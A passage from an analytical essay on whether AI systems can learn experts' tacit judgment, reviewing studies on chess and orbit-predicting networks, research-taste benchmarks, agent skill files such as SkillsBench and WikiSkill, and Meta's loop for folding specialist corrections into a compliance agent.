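That exception applies to some of Patel's examples but not others. Suppose a lawyer becomes good at a type of lawsuit after 200 cases, and a model needs 200,000. Ten thousand copies that each handled 20 cases a year would reach that number in one year. They could not rerun any case, but they could compare similar ones that lawyers had argued differently, much as medical researchers compare patients. But there will never be 200,000 attempts to build a space-launch company. The lack of a simulator is therefore a much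 greater obstacle for rare undertakings than for common ones, provided the people involved in the common ones let a developer combine their records.

### Paying specialists for examples

Developers can also buy experience from people who already have it. Beren Millidge, who suggested the "hive mind" arrangement to Patel, calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". In a blog post that Patel quotes, he says laboratories spend billions of dollars on doctors and other specialists, who write questions and worked answers targeting the skills that benchmarks test. The models then learn to imitate these answers. Millidge takes the need for this effort as a sign that models still lack the core ability to learn, and he now expects human-level AI slightly later than before.

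Patel sees a contradiction in the AI laboratories' position. If models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them to use Excel beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because even a firm whose recruits learn very quickly would rather teach a common tool once than have each recruit work it out separately. Patel accepts this for web browsers.

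Unlike the rules in an expert system, a worked answer can contain judgment that the specialist could not have explained to a knowledge engineer, because she does not have to know the rule behind her answer to supply it. Her written reasoning is less likely to contain that judgment. If Dreyfus is right, she made the decision by recognition and then gave the sort of reasons a beginner would need.

If Millidge's comparison is correct, AI systems would gain new skills slowly and at great expense, but copying those skills would still cost almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that $5 million of worked examples teaches a model to assess insurance claims. If the model handles 50 million claims, the examples cost ten cents a claim. The same sum spent on teaching a model to read slides for one biology laboratory, which looks at 10,000 a year, would come to $500 a slide in the first year. AI systems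 would become very good at common work and stay poor at rare work. The change would be slower and less even than the one Patel's merged experience would bring, but still large, because human professions have to pay to train every new member.

### Local and ageing expertise

Patel believes that most jobs are full of local details, such as how a biology laboratory prepares its slides, and that people make perhaps a hundred small judgments a day that depend on where they work and what happened there last week. A rule that one laboratory has learned about its slides may be wrong for a laboratory in the next building.

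Expertise also goes out of date, probably fastest in research. Researchers use "taste" to mean a feel for which experiments will be informative. It comes from experience with earlier experiments, so it improves with practice but becomes less useful as the field moves on to questions those experiments did not cover. An AI system could get a head start from textbooks, laboratory notebooks and interviews with experts. But those sources record what worked on earlier questions, and it is hard to measure how much of that carries over to new ones.

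In a simple model, a field adds *g* units of useful taste each year, and a fraction *d* of the existing stock, *S*, becomes obsolete. The stock then changes by *g* − *dS* a year and levels off at *S* = *g*/*d*. In XCON, for example, about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, so its engineers had to write or revise about 3,100 a year just to keep the system current.

Many copies that share their observations could raise *g* well above what any human team achieves. They would still need to run experiments, which take time and equipment however quickly the copies think. If they sped up the field, its questions would change sooner, so *d* would rise too. If *g* and *d* both doubled, the stock of taste would be no larger than before.

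When a rule stops working, one correction to a shared file can reach every instance that loads it, whereas the members of a human profession have to give up the old habit one at a time. But a person or an instance first has to notice the problem.

### Making the first expert and copying her

If someone could duplicate a human expert perfectly, the duplicate of one of Collins's physicists would put the fringe paper aside as quickly as the original did, though neither could state a complete rule for doing so. A trial lawyer's duplicate would not need to fight the old cases again. Dreyfus, Collins and Patel have shown why it is hard to produce the first expert, but their arguments do not apply to copying that expert. AI developers routinely make such copies, because they can copy a model's weights exactly without understanding what is in them.

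Even a perfect duplicate of an expert would make mistakes when her knowledge was local or out of date, and faster copying wouldn't prevent them. The biologist's double would misread slides in a new laboratory until she learned how its staff prepared them. If the physicist's double spent ten years away from her colleagues, she would no longer know which papers to ignore.

However, the instances that work for customers mostly have to pass on what they learn as text, not as weights. Dreyfus's doubts about putting skill into words therefore apply again when an instance tries to write down for the others what it has learned.

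## Whether models learn experts' judgment or only reproduce their answers

Suppose a company trains an AI support agent on thousands of requests handled by its best employee. She checks the tax profile whenever a customer has recently changed country. Nearly all of those customers also have a new phone number, and hardly anyone else does. The model could learn her rule, or it could learn to check the tax profile whenever the phone number is new. Either rule would match her decisions on almost every old request. The two rules would differ only for a customer who moved abroad but kept his number, or who changed his number without moving.

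High accuracy on familiar cases therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned experts' judgment or only reproduces their answers. To find out, researchers have looked inside trained networks and tested them on tasks that differ from the ones they were trained on. Much of this work concerns games, arithmetic and physics, where answers can always be checked. Newer studies concern research ideas, and nobody can tell at the outset which of those are good.

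### Chess without looking ahead

Strong chess programs such as Stockfish choose a move by searching through many possible continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested whether a network could learn to play well without search. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the value of every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million online games. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict those estimates. During play, the program picks the legal move with the highest predicted value. The largest networks, with up to 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

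Most chess positions after the opening have never occurred before, so the network can't simply have memorised its answers. It seems to have turned the results of search into something like recognition, which is what Herbert Simon thought expert intuition was. It received no explanations, so a model can evidently learn a skill from answers alone. But it had unusually many answers to learn from. Stockfish supplied 15 billion estimates, at about a twentieth of a second each. A human expert who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 4,700 years.

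Fortresses are a good test of understanding in chess. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces can't win but the opponent can't break through, so anyone who judges the position by counting pieces gets it wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a fortress in which its network finds the only move that draws and correctly rates the position as a draw, but this is a single example that the researchers picked. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) is more systematic. The researchers trained a similar network with Stockfish as its teacher and tested it on positions unlike those it had trained on. They concluded that the network combines separate things it has learned about the game.

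A chess network can learn things that are new even to experts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters by showing them example positions. All four got better at solving such positions. A person could therefore learn from a network, through well-chosen examples, knowledge that nobody had put into words.

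### Many narrow rules

A correct answer can also come from many small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) looked inside language models doing arithmetic and found what its title calls a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, respond to narrow numerical patterns and make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron makes the answers "5", "05" and "005" more likely. The researchers classified it under two rules, one about the digits of the result and one for results between 4 and 6. No single rule could do a sum, but together the rules usually produce the right answer.

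In arithmetic, many small rules are a poor substitute for the general method that every pupil learns. But diagnosing an illness or running a negotiation has no such method, and human experts may also depend on many narrow patterns, like the 50,000 types of chess position in the estimate Dreyfus cited. So finding many small rules inside a model doesn't show that it has failed to learn expertise. It matters more whether each rule has the right condition, which the phone-number rule lacks.

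### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², and his law also solved problems unrelated to orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force law that explains them.

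Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). The researchers then trained the model a little further on a small sample of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough if the network had been using Newton's law all along, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, three of which left out distance. A comparison model given the masses, velocities and relative positions as inputs produced the correct law every time.

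Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They assigned random labels to board positions, trained networks on a few of them, and measured two things:

- how consistently a network gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board;
- how well it gave different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for telling boards apart, on scales where 1 is perfect. One with no earlier exposure to the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not led the first transformer to organise what it knew around the board. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the networks often drew it wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had learned as much of the board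 as they needed to list legal moves. By analogy, a model trained to predict an expert's decisions may learn only as much of the expert's reasoning as it needs to predict decisions in the kinds of cases on record.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a later paper by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traced part of the failure in physics to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network initially treated as unrelated symbols. It never learned accurately which bins were next to each other, so it could not reliably work out distances. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and the network learned Kepler's ellipses.

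Newton's forces appeared clearly in the network's internal activity only when the network was limited to the two most recent positions. Reading the forces off that activity then gave an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when the network could see 100 positions. The dimensions of the ellipse were easier to read off when the network saw more positions, with an *R*² of about 0.998 for 100 positions and 0.9 for two.

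Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is going, which is all that Newton's law requires, but fitting an ellipse reliably takes more of the path. By letting the network see less of the path, Liu and colleagues kept it from relying on ellipses, the easier method. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the wrong network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training. They also show only that the forces are present inside the network. Vafa and colleagues note that a network can contain a quantity without using it, so they preferred to study how a network learns something new.

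The same method might help with expert records, since a support agent that never sees phone numbers can't learn the phone-number rule. But Liu and colleagues knew from physics what to hide from the network. With tacit knowledge, nobody has a list of the cues that the expert ignores.

### Learning from what journals publish

Experienced researchers rely on taste to judge whether an idea deserves a year's work, because they can't look up the answer. The papers that a field's journals accept are a record of its collective taste. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used that record to train models in eight fields, including psychology, economics and management.

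The researchers sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They then reduced published articles to short pitches that contained only the research question and the theory. The models had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. Each model trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches from its field and was tested on pitches from articles published after June 2025. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model in each field scored from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

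In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four tiers and for a simpler task, choosing the higher-ranked of two pitches.

| Judge (management) | Four tiers (guessing: 25) | Pairs (guessing: 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on journal outcomes | 59.2 | not given |
| GPT-4.1, trained on journal outcomes | 55.0 | 84.3 |
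| GPT-4.1, without this training | near 25 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of 11 leading general models | 38.8 | 77.3 |
| Average of the 11 general models | 31.1 | not given |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6 | not given |
| Average single expert | 36.2 | not given |

GPT-5.5, a newer general model, showed the same pattern in a later check in May 2026, scoring 27.1 per cent on the management tiers.

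The trained models' lead over the experts is less impressive than it looks. Each expert rated eight pitches, so a "majority" usually meant about three people, and Gong and colleagues left out 31 of the 120 pitches because the vote was tied. The experts also agreed moderately on which ideas were better but hardly at all on which tier an idea belonged to. Much of the models' advantage may therefore come from having learned where the tier boundaries are, from thousands of labelled examples that the experts never saw.

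The general models' results suggest this too. Six of the 11 never called a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches into a single tier. A model that uses the scale this badly will score near 25 per cent even if it can tell good ideas from bad. On pairs, which don't require a scale, GPT-4.1 got 76.0 per cent right before special training, and training added eight points. So the training improved the model's ordering of ideas, but by much less than the four-tier scores suggest.

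### Quality or the habits of journals

Gong and colleagues argue that the models learned more than superficial features of the text, because the same models performed near chance before training. That doesn't follow, because training could have taught the models which superficial features go with which tier, just as records could teach the support agent that new phone numbers go with tax problems.

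Their test with shortened pitches is more informative. They cut each pitch down to a brief statement of the idea, removing much of the theoretical framing and the language about contributions to the field. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, but the score of the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. Most of the small model's skill seems to have depended on the wording. The large model had learned something beyond the wording, but this could still be which topics the top journals in a field favour, if they favour certain ones.

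The models were also much less accurate outside the field they were trained on. After training on management alone, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9 per cent in the other seven fields, well above guessing but far below what training in each field achieved. Training on older management articles worked better than that, but not as well as training on recent ones. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the new articles, against 58.3 for the same model trained on recent ones, so it lost about a third of its lead over guessing. Measurements of how research taste becomes outdated are rare, but some of this drop may be because the older set was about a quarter smaller. The model trained on older articles called too many ideas "exceptional", which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the top journals.

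Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model could predict the tier of the journal that published a pitch. Each pitch is labeled with that tier, so a weak article in a famous journal counts as exceptional. The data also exclude ideas that every journal rejected. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that tiers stand in for a field's verdict and don't measure merit, and that models may learn journals' preference for incremental work over new directions.

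They nevertheless present the result as Collins's collective tacit knowledge in a form that a computer can use. Some evidence supports this. General models given a rubric derived from experts still scored close to chance on the tiers. A model that Gong and colleagues trained to reason in words before answering scored 40.3 per cent, well below the models trained to give only the label. Polanyi or Dreyfus would have expected this if the judgment is hard to explain. However, Collins's physicists were deciding whether to take an outsider's paper seriously at all, and a model trained only on work from a field's recognised journals has had no examples of that decision to learn from.

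### Learning from citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations instead of journals' decisions. The researchers built about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had received significantly more citations. Their model, Scientific Judge, read the titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and was rewarded for picking the more cited paper.

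The model saw each pair of papers twice, in both orders, and was counted as correct only if it was right both times. A model that flips a coin would score 25 per cent, and one that always picks the first paper would score zero. The smallest model rose from 5.3 per cent before training to 61.9 after it, and much of that gain probably came from learning to answer consistently. The best Scientific Judge rose from 69.7 per cent to 82.7, while GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 81.6 without this training.

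This judgment carried over fairly well. The best model scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, later than any in its training data. When Tong and colleagues trained it only on computer science, it still improved by three to seven points in mathematics and physics. It also got better at predicting which papers reviewers at a machine-learning conference had rated more highly.

Tong and colleagues also checked for some misleading cues. They tested the models on pairs of papers linked to the same professor, in case the models were guessing which papers came from famous groups, and on pairs matched by topic, in case they were recognising fashionable topics. The trained models beat their untrained versions by 8 to 12 points in both tests, so fame and broad subject can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the improvement could still come from predicting popularity. In one published example,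 the model chooses a paper by considering its topic, practical relevance and "citation momentum", as someone would when predicting which paper will be popular.

Close comparisons seem to be much harder. Late in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at ranking 38 papers on one narrow subject, reinforcement learning for language models, by how quickly the papers gathered citations. A longer technical summary of each paper didn't help much. Even when Gemini was given the full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results, its ranking correlated with the true one at only about 0.5. Those papers all had at least 20 citations, whereas Tong and colleagues had chosen pairs with a clear winner.

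Judging ideas is also easier than coming up with them. Tong and colleagues used a Scientific Judge to train another model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. In each round, the model wrote several proposals, the judge compared each pair, and each proposal earned a reward equal to its share of wins. Three general models then compared the trained model's proposals with those it produced before training, and chose the trained model's 81.5 per cent of the time.

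This result deserves little weight for two reasons. First, when Tong and colleagues repeated the training using as the judge an ordinary model that had never trained on citations, the win rate was still 73.0 per cent. So most of the improvement came from learning to produce ideas that a language model rates highly, and only a smaller part from anything in the citation record. Second, language models also gave the final verdict and, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has carried out the ideas.

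### Predicting researchers' preferences

Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals for *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic. The proposals started from questions that real projects had set out to answer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

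At first, another researcher shared a given preference 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the discussions, counting only preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements had come from misreadings, but more came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or different views of what made a project valuable. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that experienced researchers match the preferred answer on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

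The test covered 19 models, the newest from July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest with 60 per cent, just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59. Anthropic's later Opus 5 scored 51, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.

With only 92 pairs, chance would move a score up or down by about five points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score nearly 60 per cent, and the actual average was about 52. Fable 5's first place is therefore weak evidence of any research judgment. Its improvement with extra reasoning is somewhat better evidence. It scored 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly and 60 at its highest reasoning setting, and extra reasoning raised its score by a similar amount when it had to rate one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But the 12-point gain amounts to 11 pairs, and both formats used the same pairs.

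If the effect is real, it contrasts with the journal study, where more reasoning gave GPT-5.5 no advantage. This may be because a safety proposal includes a plan, and a careful reader can work out whether the plan would answer the question, whereas Gong and colleagues had removed the methods from their pitches.

Baig and colleagues also found direct signs of imitation. They gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, which might pass on taste without any training. The examples helped only some of the models. Baig and colleagues often saw crude rules in the models' explanations, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. These rules are like the phone-number rule, but this time the models learned them from a few examples in the context window.

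The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

One of the ten researchers supplied about 40 per cent of the preferred answers, so the target partly reflects her personal judgment. A low score could mean that a model has poor judgment, or that it has good judgment that differs from hers.

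### Cases built to mislead

To tell a learned heuristic from an imitation, somebody has to build cases in which the expert's reason and the convenient cue lead to different answers. For the support agent, there are four kinds of customer:

| Customer | Expert | Model that learned her rule | Model that learned the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, new number | Check tax profile | Check tax profile | Check tax profile |
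| Moved, same number | Check tax profile | Check tax profile | Reset account |
| Stayed, new number | Reset account | Reset account | Check tax profile |
| Stayed, same number | Reset account | Reset account | Reset account |

Almost all customers in ordinary records either moved and got a new number or did neither. On a test made up of customers who did only one of the two, one model would get every answer right and the other would get every answer wrong.

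The fortress positions in chess come close to this, because counting pieces gives the wrong answer. The tests of research taste mostly remove a cue rather than make it point to the wrong answer, as when Tong and colleagues matched pairs by professor or Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches. In a harder test, experts would rewrite a weak idea in the language of a leading journal and a strong one in plain words, and researchers would check which the model rates higher. Ideas that leading journals rejected but that later proved important would also work.

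People building such cases need to know which cues mislead. When that knowledge is tacit, they have to draw it out with the kind of interviewing that worked with the neonatal nurses. Infants whose signs of infection are the opposite of an adult's would be a ready-made test for a model that learned medicine mostly from adult patients.

Experts should take the same test, since surface cues may mislead them too. The physician who spread typhoid while checking his own predictions would have left excellent records. A model that learned from them could agree with him in every case, including cases built to mislead, and be as wrong as he was. The test's answers therefore have to come from what happened afterwards, not from the expert's opinion. In research, that means carrying out the projects. Each proposal in TASTE was for a project of about four months, with two researchers and up to $15,000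 of computing a month. Running all 50 in the benchmark would take about 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million in computing, which is probably why everyone has so far relied on journals, citations and opinions instead.

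## Whether written skills carry expertise, and whether models can write them

A company can write an expert's rule in a skill file and give the file to all its support agents, without training a model on the expert's decisions. The file helps only if its contents are right and the agents find, open and follow it.

### How an agent uses a skill file

A skill is a folder with one compulsory file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description and continues with instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts, templates, reference documents or worked examples. An agent normally uses it in three steps:

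1. The harness puts the name and description of every available skill into the context window but leaves out the instructions.
2. The agent compares the descriptions with its task and opens the SKILL.md file of any skill that seems to fit.
3. It follows the instructions, and it opens a reference document or runs a script only when they call for it.

An agent loads most of a skill's text into its context window only when needed, an approach developers call progressive disclosure. This lets one agent have many skills available.

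For the tax rule, the company might write a skill called "failed-payments" with the description "Use when a customer's payment does not go through". Its instructions would be to check the tax profile first if the customer has recently changed country, and a script could look up the date of the change. If the author had called the skill "tax-profile-corrections" instead, an agent might never open it, because it doesn't know at the start of a request that the problem involves tax. The author has to describe the skill by what an agent can see before reading the rule.

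### How much experts' skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of skills by having agents do the same tasks with and without them. The researchers chose 87 tasks in eight fields from 400 submitted by 142 contributors. A human specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28. A program checks each result, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Contributors took the skills from public repositories or their own earlier work, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a solution, for example by containing the expected output.

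Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. On average, skills raised the share of successful attempts from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. (Papers that quote earlier versions of the benchmark give other figures.) All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Li and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the room for improvement:

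*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

The average was 25.5 per cent, so skills prevented about a quarter of the failures.

Written skills can apparently make up for a large difference between models. In the OpenHands harness, MiniMax M3 passed 53.0 per cent of the time with skills, slightly more than the much stronger GPT-5.5 did without them (51.5). But how much a model gains also depends on the harness, the software around it. With the same skill files, Opus 4.7 reached 61.2 per cent in Claude Code and 53.1 in OpenHands.

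The gains varied a lot by field:

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 14 |
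| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most in fields where a model's training data contained little specialised procedure, such as scientific signal processing, and least in fields the data covered extensively, such as programming. Some fields have too few tasks for their exact ranking to mean much.

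Short skills, with at most three modules, also worked better than larger or exhaustive bundles. A long file takes up more of the context window, and much of it may repeat what the model already knows. Harder tasks may also have had longer skills, which would make length look more harmful than it is.

The average gain probably overstates what a skill would do for an arbitrary task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills also contain more than rules of thumb. In one task, the agent has to find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days, which they consider close to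 a step-by-step solution. A hydrologist might well know all of this, but the web address is a fact and the code is a procedure. SkillsBench therefore shows that files can pass on a specialist's working knowledge, but not how much of the benefit came from rules of thumb.

### Skills that models write in advance

If a model could write equally good skills itself, a company wouldn't need the specialist. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the combinations. The agent first wrote its own skills, using a tool that Anthropic provides for the purpose, and then attempted the task with only those skills. All three did worse than with no skills at all:

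| Agent | Pass rate without skills (%) | Change with its own skills (points) | Change with experts' skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Li and colleagues identified three causes from the records of these attempts. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written. Sometimes writing them took effort it would otherwise have spent on the task. The skills it did use sometimes contained confidently stated mistakes.

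The effort spent writing the file matters less in practice than in this test, which counted all of it against a single task. A company would write the file once and use it for thousands of requests. Mistakes in the file would do more damage in a company, since every agent that loaded it would repeat them.

Unsurprisingly, the skills did not help. The agent wrote them before it had tried the task, so it had no new experience to record. Of the three steps by which a lesson spreads, it had skipped acquiring the lesson. It could only write out what was already in its weights, which it could have used anyway. An expert's file, by contrast, contains things the model did not know.

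### Finding the right file among thousands

In SkillsBench, the agent has only a few skills to choose from, and all of them are relevant. Li and colleagues counted more than two million skills in public collections, so an agent that searches one of these has a much harder choice. Liu and colleagues tested what happens then. They gathered 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under conditions that became steadily more realistic. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were:

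| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' skills for the task, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4 |
| The same skills, but the agent decides which to load | 51.2 |
| The same skills, mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| The agent searches the large collection, which includes the experts' skills | 40.1 |
| The agent searches the large collection, without the experts' skills | 38.4 |
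| None | 35.4 |

The experts' skills added 20 points when the agent was required to load them, but fewer than five when it had to find them in the large collection. About three quarters of the benefit disappeared even though the collection contained the right files.

Part of the loss comes from the search. The best method let the agent try several queries and inspect the results, and on average about two thirds of the experts' skills appeared among its top five. A single search with the task description found 47 per cent, and keyword searches found 27 per cent. The agent also left useful files unopened. When only the experts' skills were available, Claude loaded all of them in just 49 per cent of attempts. Adding a few plausible but irrelevant skills, to bring the total to five, reduced that to 31 per cent.

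Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills is usually not what holds agents back. Their conclusion is mostly compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict, because they gave their agents a small, relevant set of skills. Claude gained only about four points when told to load them all. Agents also don't always make good use of the files they open. Kimi K2.5 opened skills far more often than Claude did but passed no more tasks when it had to load all of them.

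Kimi and a Qwen model scored lower with the experts' skills removed from the collection than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues think irrelevant skills misled the models. That may be true, but the drops were only 2 and 0.8 points, small enough to be chance.

An agent can recover part of the loss by rewriting the skills it finds to suit the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark that had no skills written specifically for it, finding and rewriting skills raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. Rewriting helped much less on SkillsBench when the collection contained no relevant skills.

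These results support Patel's worry that a growing pile of notes becomes hard to use, at least for a large, unorganised public collection. A company with a few dozen skills could avoid most of the problem by writing clear descriptions and deleting old files.

### Skills built from graded attempts

Models can write useful skills when they have something to learn from. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, describe a system, developed mainly at Google Research, that starts with no skills and builds them from an agent's successes and failures. It divides the available tasks into a training set, a validation set and a final test set, and then repeats four steps:

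1. An agent attempts the training tasks with the current skills, and the system keeps a full record of each attempt.
2. A second agent reads a sample of successes and failures, works out what caused them, and adds its findings to a wiki, which is a set of linked pages.
3. A third agent reads the wiki and any records it needs, then proposes one change to one skill.
4. The system tries the changed skill on the validation tasks. It keeps the change only if the score is higher than the best so far, and otherwise restores the old version.

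The system keeps the wiki even when it rejects a change, and the wiki includes a list of past attempts and their scores, so the third agent doesn't propose the same failed idea again. Tang and colleagues found that the wiki was critical to the gains, although the system developed worse skills if the agent doing the tasks could read the wiki during training.

Researchers tested five models on mathematics, web search, spreadsheets, questions about long documents, and a simulated household. In most cases, written skills improved performance on tasks the system had not seen. Average scores rose by 12.3 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, 17.5 for one with 9 billion and 23.9 for one with 27 billion. The 9-billion model scored 47.4 per cent with its skills, higher than the 27-billion model's 39.4 per cent without any.

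The skills also worked for models that had not written them. In the simulated household, the 9-billion model scored 63.4 per cent with its own skill and 70.2 per cent with one that the 27-billion model had developed. A strong model could therefore learn a job once and pass the skill to cheaper models. The scores also suggest that the smaller model could follow better instructions than it could write.

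WikiSkill addresses all three problems that Li and colleagues found. It puts the whole skill into the agent's instructions, so the agent doesn't have to find it. It writes the skill before the test, so the writing takes no effort away from the test. A confident mistake gets into the skill only if the validation score rises anyway.

The check is only as good as the validation tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash got every household validation task right before it had any skills, so the system stopped with nothing to improve. It then scored 85.9 per cent on the final test, so it still had something to learn that the validation tasks did not reveal. The method also needs many tasks with known answers. A support company could collect these by recording whether each customer's next payment went through, but somebody who runs one election campaign every four years would have too few.

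Tang and colleagues compared their system's skills with using no skills and with skills from three other automatic methods. They did not compare them with experts' skills, so the gains don't show whether the system could replace a specialist.

### Meta's loop for expert corrections

In September 2026, Meta described an agent that helps its staff assess products in one area of compliance. The agent's feedback comes from specialists instead of known answers. Its knowledge is stored in more than 200 text files, some of which state the company's position on a question or define terms. Separate files, called recipes, explain how to do an analysis and contain no facts about the subject.

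When a specialist corrects the agent, the correction goes through six steps:

1. The specialist tells the agent during ordinary work that a conclusion is wrong or incomplete, and the system saves the conversation.
2. The system lists the files the agent had used and checks whether it could have reached the right conclusion from them. If so, the recipe is at fault. If not, some knowledge is missing. If the specialists disagree among themselves, people have to discuss it.
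3. Several agents work out the smallest edit that would fix the problem. Another agent sees only the edit, without the reasons for it, and looks for contradictions. An ordinary program checks for broken links and files that have grown too long.
4. The agent handles the original case again, and nobody tells it that this is a test. A separate judge compares the result with the specialist's correction without knowing what has changed.
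5. The agent answers a set of older questions, which shows whether the edit has spoiled something that used to work. These are called regression tests.
6. A specialist reviews the edit and decides whether to accept it. The corrected case then joins the regression tests.

If the new edit fails the replay or the regression tests, the system goes back and writes another.

Diagnosing the agent's mistakes was harder than Meta expected. The first version of its system relied on how the specialist phrased her correction, which often led to the wrong diagnosis. If she supplied information, the system classified the problem as missing knowledge, and if she redirected the agent, it classified the problem as a faulty procedure. Suppose a specialist told the support agent, "This customer moved to Spain last month." She could say this whether the agent lacked the tax rule or had the rule but never checked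 the customer's country. The agent may need a new rule, or it may need its steps reordered.

Most of this loop resembles how MYCIN was built, but in Meta's version language models do the work of the knowledge engineer. Meta says that such edits used to take weeks, and that a specialist can now review one in 30 seconds. The specialist still has to notice the mistake, so she can't correct a judgment she never sees the agent make.

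Meta reports that after six weeks of development, its specialists rated the agent's work useful "almost all the time", and assessments that had taken days took minutes. It does not say how many assessments this covers, how often they were wrong, or how many corrections the system processed. Meta also reports no regressions, but this means only that the agent still passed the tests in the collection. Those tests would not have detected an edit that made the agent worse at kinds of cases they didn't cover.

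Meta's account mentions no test on new cases of the same kind. A rule that applied only to the customer who had moved to Spain would pass the replay, and would also pass the regression tests if it changed nothing else. The reviewer would probably notice a rule that narrow, but she might miss a condition that was only slightly too narrow.

The loop also treats the specialists' opinion as correct. That is reasonable in compliance, where the right answer often depends on the position the company has chosen. In medicine, the same loop could have stored the typhoid physician's hunches and added a regression test to keep later changes from removing them.

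### Anthropic's experiments with notes and dreaming

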